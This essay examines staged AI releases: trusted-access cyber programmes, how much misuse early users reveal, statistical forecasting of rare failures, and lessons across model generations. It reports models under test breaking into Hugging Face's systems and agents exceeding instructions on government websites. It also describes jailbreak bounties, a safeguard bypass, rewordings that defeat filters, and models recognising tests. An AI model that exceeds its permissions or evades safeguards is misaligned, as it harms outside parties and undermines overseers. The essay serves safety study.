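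Longer testing carries its own risks. On 21 July 2026, a day after the post about the long-running model, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing internal security tests with reduced safeguards had broken into Hugging Face's systems without the company's consent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the two as separate incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed early signs in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related problem in July did not understand the significance of those signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

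A model that OpenAI had not released therefore harmed outsiders, during work meant to make release safer. In September the company paused training for the second time in three months after its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now treats staff use as a separate stage between research and release, with its own tests and monitoring.

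## How do trusted-access programmes work, and what can they teach?

A trusted-access programme often gives people outside the company their first chance to use a dangerous model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such programmes for models with strong hacking skills. The programmes check who is asking as well as the request itself, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send the same request. A filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell them apart.

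The security practitioner Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the identity checks in trusted-access programmes with those that banks make on new customers. Banks must tie every account to a real identity, and the AI companies tie offensive security research to a named person and organisation. A verified name doesn't prove good intentions, but it gives users something to lose if they misuse the model.

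### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the reason for restricting the model to a small number of partners, and says the company's formal safety policy did not require the restriction.

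Anthropic announced the arrangement on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that partners could run large scans without paying, and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program" because it gives defenders a capability that others can't yet have.

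Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and classifiers monitored what they did. Anthropic sorted the activity that might be misuse into three categories:

- Prohibited use, such as building a computer worm, for which hardly anyone has an innocent reason.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, which some defenders need to do but which could cause great harm.
- Dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is usually innocent.

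The classifiers flagged activity but did not block it, because Anthropic had vetted the partners and did not want to delay their work. In a public model, Anthropic planned to block prohibited work, such as building worms, and to block exploit writing in many or most cases.

By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

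In August Anthropic began to widen access without letting more people give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic learns less from these customers because it never sees what they would have asked for.

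### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself. Other security professionals could apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser filters on weaker models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the programme would include Mythos and have three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's public models still block most cybersecurity work.

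| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Teams authorised to attack critical systems, such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

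According to its help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a passport or similar document, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs further proof, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members join automatically.

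Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things. Members must also secure their accounts, since anyone who steals a trusted account gets its privileges. Red Team organisations, for example, have to run background checks and use devices they control.

By default, Anthropic stores what members ask and what the model answers, and people review alerts from its automated systems. However, organisations already exempt from storage can stay exempt for internal work, so Anthropic can learn much less about misuse from them.

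Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. By late November both programmes offered Anthropic's newest model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology filters still apply to a penetration tester.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check. In April OpenAI added more tiers and, for the highest, a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber that can analyse compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's, which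 then admitted only about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by accepting individuals who verify their identity.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ, using an already public security flaw. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but would not run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would also do so. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

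In August OpenAI offered two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier removes the filters around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red tier gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out a set of advanced hacking requests. Sol carried out 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, so nearly all the resistance to these requests came from the model's own training. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, carried out 95.0%.

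One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use such a program as easily as a tester, so at this level safety depends heavily on choosing the right users and protecting their accounts. OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys from 1 September. It also monitors use and makes members attest that their work is legal.

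The latest model in the programme, GPT-6 Cyber, is a much bigger step in capability. OpenAI released it on 5 November, at first only to selected Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the restriction to fears that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks. The model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the new model's hacking ability Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers, so the trusted-access programme now includes a staged release.

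### Early access for the US government

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a stage of government access before a model reaches its first trusted partners. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners jointly with the government.

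Under the order, this cannot be read as a mandatory licence. But a voluntary arrangement can still involve pressure, and later that month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public may wait much longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after partners have had access.

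Government specialists may know about attack methods that a company's testers don't. The extra stage could therefore reveal a lot about what a model can do, although outsiders may never see the results of classified tests.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, in which the outsiders were a handful of people in a private Discord group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from another company, Mercor. They had used the model continuously from that first day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later.

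Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The details of what the group did therefore come mainly from Bloomberg's reporting.

If that reporting is right, the restriction failed on its first day, and vetting the partners could not have prevented it, because the group got in through a contractor. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model. That is a guess, but a well-funded spy agency would presumably have put more effort into getting access than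 the Discord group did.

Anthropic's monitoring did not lead it to cut the group off in those two weeks. The classifiers screened for dangerous requests, so they may have had nothing to flag if the group avoided hacking. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can block unauthorised access once it discovers how people are getting in. But a developer that counts only its approved users may underestimate how many people can use the model and how much harm they could do.

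### What trusted users can reveal

Before Glasswing began, Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, so it knew a lot about what the model could do. Restricted access let outsiders check what it could do. Ten experts at the security company XBOW found that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than the older Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a later version could break into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The research group Epoch AI gathered about 15 sets of hacking tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

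The partners contributed evidence about usefulness that no test could have supplied, including how quickly real organisations can repair the flaws a model finds. In April the Firefox developer Mozilla said it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. By October Glasswing had uncovered more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to the Japanese trade writer 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*. Yet when Anthropic (2026) launched a wider effort to help defenders that month, it concluded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Partners had learned that flaws were now easy to find but took longer to check, report and patch.

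Trusted users also help expose false alarms, because they have legitimate work to do and complain when a filter stops it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less partly because researchers had objected to the previous version. Glasswing could have supplied even better data, because its classifiers flagged partners' work without blocking it, which let Anthropic see how often honest professionals would have been blocked.

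These programmes reveal much less about how hostile strangers will behave. The developer has tried to exclude them, and anyone who gets in anyway knows that the developer has their name and may be reading their requests. Trusted users also have little need for jailbreaks when the developer has relaxed the safeguards for them. A programme might still catch a dishonest employee, a stolen account or a false application. But if hundreds of vetted companies use a model for months without misusing it, that is mostly evidence that the vetting worked.

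### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it could not make Mythos-level capabilities public without highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and said these safeguards were robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

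The two statements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic had lowered its standard for precision. In the first, it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but Fable's were deliberately imprecise. The weaker Opus 4.8 answered whenever a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, which included most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This explains how it could release the model sooner, but not why its judgement of the filters' strength changed within a week.

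In its launch announcement, Anthropic relied on adversarial tests to argue that Fable's safeguards were strong. It had offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Outside red teams had not found one for long hacking tasks either. One outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

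A thousand hours is only about half a year of full-time work for one person, and criminals with money at stake could spend far more. It is also worrying that the institute made progress in so little time. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale, and it required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days to help with this. The decision therefore depended on monitoring after release as well as on the filters, and the announcement included no test results for that monitoring.

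Anthropic mentioned Glasswing as an example of the good that such models can do, but did not cite the partners' experience with Mythos Preview as evidence that the safeguards would hold. The partners could hardly have tested Fable's filters in their ordinary work, because their version did not block their requests. They had two months to repair flaws before the launch, which would limit the damage if the filters failed. Their flagged requests may also have helped Anthropic adjust the classifiers, but the company did not say so.

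In April, Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. This kind of public release, called iterative deployment, can show how strangers attack the filters. The Fable announcement compares the new model's test results with those of earlier Opus models, but gives no figures on what the public tried to do with those earlier models.

Some customers had early access to Fable, but Anthropic did not describe a stage like OpenAI's for DALL·E 2, in which a limited number of ordinary users tried the filtered model. It did phase Fable into subscription plans, but only because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. A limited public stage would have provided some evidence about attacks and false alarms. Anthropic left much of that learning until after the launch. Three days after the launch, a White House directive led it to suspend the model, according to Bloomberg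 Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it expected the new model's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's, according to SecurityWeek. Part of that difference may be because Opus 5 is less dangerous, since Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive hacking.

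## How many early users, and of what kind, does it take to see misuse?

Anthropic would have learned about misuse from a limited public release of Fable 5 only if some of the people it admitted had attempted misuse and its monitoring had caught them. The chance of that depends on the share of users who misuse the system in a given way (*p*), the chance that monitoring catches each of them (*d*), and the number of users (*n*).

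Each user has a probability of *pd* of being a misuser whom the developer catches, and so a probability of 1 − *pd* of producing no detected case. If users act independently, the chance that all *n* of them produce none is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 forges invoices with a system and monitoring catches half of the forgers, so the developer detects 1 forger per 20,000 users on average. With 1,000 early users, the developer has about a 5% chance of detecting at least one forger. It would need about 60,000 users for a 95% chance. At the same rate of misuse, 100 million users would include 10,000 forgers.

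If vetting makes forgers a hundred times rarer, the developer needs about 6 million vetted users for the same 95% chance. A programme like Project Glasswing, with about 200 organisations, is far too small for that.

| Early users | Chance of seeing a case if 1 in 10,000 misuse the system | Chance if vetting cuts that to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
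| 60,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 6 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

(Monitoring catches half of the misusers in every row.)

DALL·E 2's preview began with about 200 users and added up to 1,000 a week. At that pace, OpenAI would have taken more than a year to reach 60,000 users. The 3 million images that Jang reported came from a small sample of people, so they could reveal misuse that many users were tempted to try, but probably not misuse that appeals to 1 person in 10,000.

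A rate of 1 in 10,000 is plausible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models produced forbidden content in real ChatGPT conversations. Automated graders classed about 11 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses as non-violent wrongdoing, 16 as violent wrongdoing and 5 as extremism. These rates are per response rather than per user and leave out requests that the model refused, so they give only a rough idea of *p*.

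A single case may also be too little to act on. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of bad behaviour by the models themselves, they assumed they would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in their sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, they could therefore rule out only behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. By that standard, the developer with the invoice forgers would need about 400,000 users instead of 60,000.

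The formula is also too optimistic if misusers sign up together. For example, if forgers sign up in gangs of ten, a small group of early users will usually include no forgers.

The developer can't choose *p*, but it can improve *d*, and doubling *d* halves the number of users it needs. If its monitoring can't recognise a kind of misuse, though, adding users won't help the developer see it. That was nearly the case with the North Korean workers who used Claude, because most of their requests were for ordinary programming.

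### When no misuse appears

A developer that sees no misuse among its *n* early users can still work out how common misuse might be. Let *q* = *pd*, the rate of detected misuse. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no misuse is the one that gives a 5% chance of seeing none, so (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

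If nobody among *n* users produces a detected case, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 users, that is 0.3%, which would still allow 300,000 detected cases among 100 million users. If monitoring catches only half of the misusers, there could be 600,000 misusers. The true number may well be zero, but the developer can't determine that from the early release.

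People who monitor the safety of medicines use the same rule when a side effect fails to appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Subgroups in a small release have few users, so their upper bounds are higher. If 50 of the 1,000 early users are teenagers and none of them misuses the system, the upper bound on the rate of misuse among teenagers is 6%.

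### Side effects that trials missed

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, reached the US market in August 1998. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that in earlier trials of this and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. So did 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and a closer look at the cases found no link to the vaccine.

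By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated that chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination, so the count didn't look unusual. But doctors don't report every case, so the true number could have been much higher. CDC didn't know *d*, so it couldn't turn the count into a rate. Early data from Minnesota and northern California suggested a higher risk, but neither study was large enough to establish one.

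CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations and started larger investigations, which found that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield before it went on sale. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only about one extra case among them.

The drug company Merck was then developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it didn't carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of whom received a placebo. Staff phoned or visited every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Merck thus increased *n* and also raised *d* almost to 1. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield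 would have triggered the trial's stopping rules 85% to 91% of the time.

Merck's trial vaccinated about 35,000 infants and found no increase in the risk of intussusception. Studies in some countries later found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to the literature review *Childhood Intussusception*. At that rate, the infants vaccinated in the trial would have had less than one extra case on average.

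AI developers have a harder task than Merck had in its trial with infants in at least one respect, because people who intend to misuse a system can hide what they are doing or wait until the early stage of the release is over.

### Who is missing from an early group

Vetting lowers *p* by an amount the developer doesn't know. The hundredfold reduction above is only an illustration, and a developer would have to observe unvetted users as well to measure the real one. Adding more vetted users would eventually help reveal misuse, if some misusers pass the vetting.

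Skilled attackers have good reason to wait for general release. If someone uses a jailbreak during a preview, the developer may notice it and strengthen the filter. After general release, the same person can hide among millions of accounts. If all such attackers wait, *p* is zero for their kind of misuse, and the developer will see none of it however many early users it admits. It is hard to find out how many wait, because they leave no trace while waiting. At least some people don't wait, since the Discord group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though it avoided hacking.

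Early groups may also leave out whole languages, regions or age groups. A developer can't learn from English-speaking professionals, however many it adds, how teenagers will use a system to bully classmates or which frauds will work in a country where people pay by text message.

People in different groups also phrase requests differently, and a model's safeguards can depend heavily on phrasing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick anyone. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the open-weight model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective rewording raised that to about one in five. This suggests that a safeguard could hold for the early users and fail for people who ask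 for the same thing in other words. The experiment didn't test translations, so it doesn't show how large the differences between languages are.

Members of a trusted-access programme who intend misuse and know they are monitored will probably disguise their purpose or use another system, which lowers both *d* and *p*. Admitting more people on the same terms does not change this.

Finally, users share methods. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 can discover a certain jailbreak, but 1 in 100 would use it after reading about it on a forum. Among 1,000 early users, the chance that anyone discovers it is only about 10%. Among 100 million, about 10,000 can discover it, and if one of them publishes the method, a million people may use it. So *p* rises with the size of the release, and an accurate measurement from the early stage can still be a hundred times too low for general release. A larger early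 stage reduces this bias only as it approaches the scale of general release.

### Paying people to attack

A developer can hire people to attack the system instead of waiting for someone to misuse it. Every tester then attempts misuse, so the number of users matters much less than whether the testers have the skill and think of the right method. A bug bounty, which rewards anyone who finds a weakness, reaches people the developer would not have thought to hire.

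The launch of Fable 5 shows the limits of both. The bounty before the launch turned up no universal jailbreak, but within three days of general release, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

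Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, and it considered the bypass minor. If that is right, the bounty result still holds, because the bounty concerned universal jailbreaks and this bypass was narrow. But Anthropic still had to deal with a bypass that its tests had not led it to block. When it restored the model, it opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit further jailbreaks related to hacking.

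Adversarial tests are also a poor guide to how often a problem will occur. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common when OpenAI replaced one model with the next. One used prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had previously made models misbehave, and the other used a random sample of ordinary conversations. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times, which is about what chance would produce.

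### Sampling at random

This result supports another remedy, choosing early users by lottery. If a developer draws 60,000 people at random from a waiting list, it can apply the rule of three to everyone on the list. It could also compare the people it admitted with those still waiting, much as Merck compared vaccinated infants with the placebo group. A lottery would not reach attackers who never join the list, and one person could enter many times under false names. The developer would also be admitting some misusers on purpose, which is hard to defend when even one case of misuse could be catastrophic.

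Williams and colleagues found a way to use random samples without giving anyone access to the new model. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. Graders then counted how often the replacements broke the rules. The method also has an advantage over ordinary tests, which models often recognise as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the model's sessions in traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of its real conversations and a similar share of those simulated with this method.

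The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later observed. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better on behaviour whose rate changed substantially. The worst forecast, for responses that used the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found it in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

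The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, outside software that connects to the models, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful misuser could well be in one of those groups. When the team used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a modest loss of accuracy, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts of their own.

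### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone repeats it often enough. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. With one attempt per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but with 10,000 attempts at each, 74% produced at least one. A developer can therefore learn more from a small test by measuring how close each request came to succeeding, as well as counting failures.

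In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures that had not yet occurred. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. They found that the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows, and that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same proportion.

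For example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 60. A developer that had tested only 1,000 requests, and had probably seen no failure, could expect trouble at 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

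One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an early warning is still useful to a developer whose own test found no problems.

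Forecasting was also easier in the experiments than it would be in a real release. Another AI model wrote all the requests, and most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas popular systems handle billions a day.

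Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampled answers from it and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each such answer. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, each counting as a thousandth, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

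This method requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a hosted model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end badly.

These methods can compensate for having few requests, but not for having the wrong kind of user. They estimate how a model will respond to a given set of requests, but can't estimate how many people will make such requests or what else those people will think of. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would resemble the early ones, but acknowledged that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They suggested drawing the test requests from past use or a small beta test. If the beta testers are vetted professionals, the forecast will describe use by many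 more vetted professionals.

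## Does what is learned from one model hold for the next?

Iterative deployment depends on lessons from one model carrying over to the next, which is usually more capable. OpenAI's fullest argument that they do is in its March 2025 safety statement. The statement contrasts two views of how AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person.

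On the discontinuous view, AI systems will go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single jump. No earlier system would resemble the one that matters, so developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. OpenAI now holds the continuous view, on which the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers would then make each system safe by learning from the one before it, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

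OpenAI says lessons from earlier models, or from other training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It was writing about whether models will behave well by default, but the same caution applies equally to misuse. OpenAI also accepts that a future model may be too risky for general release. It might then give only trusted users access, or release tools that the model had made.

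The argument requires frequent releases as well as smooth progress. A developer that releases one model a year will see large differences between its models even if the technology improves a little every week. Robert Trager raised this kind of objection in his comments to Nolan about frequent releases and small changes.

A gradual improvement in a model's skill can also produce a sudden change in what people can do with it. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete about 0.6% of attacks, while one that succeeds 90% of the time will complete about 35%. A test of single steps would show only the rise from 60% to 90%, which understates how much more useful the model has become to an attacker.

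### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, helped plan the GPT-2 release and later objected to its use as an example of the discontinuous view. He wrote that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly.

The events of 2019 mostly support him, since OpenAI justified the delay by pointing to ordinary dangers such as spam and phishing. OpenAI's version also has some basis, because by the end it was withholding the full model partly as a form of practice, to give developers of more powerful systems an example to follow. That doesn't show that OpenAI believed in a jump, since it could have wanted the practice anyway.

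Ijaz reports in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* that Brundage also considered the caution necessary and responsible. Zvi defends it on similar grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that nobody in February 2019 knew what the full model would do in public and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Zvi is right to judge the decision by what was known at the time. Zvi is less convincing in adding that OpenAI tested the danger while it could still turn the model off, because OpenAI had published the weights of each version and could only withhold the next size.

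Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and called that a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. Zvi quotes a version in which OpenAI described its earlier caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems, but the statement now uses the milder "outsized". The statement also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is close to Brundage's position.

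The burden of proof matters most when the previous model caused little visible harm. A developer who expects continuity between models may take that as evidence that the next one is safe to release. Zvi argues that some new models make existing precautions ineffective or irrelevant to the new threats. He also argues that a developer who waits for visible effects while AI improves exponentially will respond too late. He still supports releasing current models with proper precautions, as long as developers use the experience partly to work out when to stop.

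### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of the continuous view, because Anthropic ran the same hacking tests on both models. One of these tests, CyberGym, measures whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of each. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, according to Anthropic's system card. A developer who looked only at that result would have seen steady progress.

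The models differed much more in how well they wrote exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that normally contains an attack. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

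Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded, on a five-level scale, the worst crash a model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

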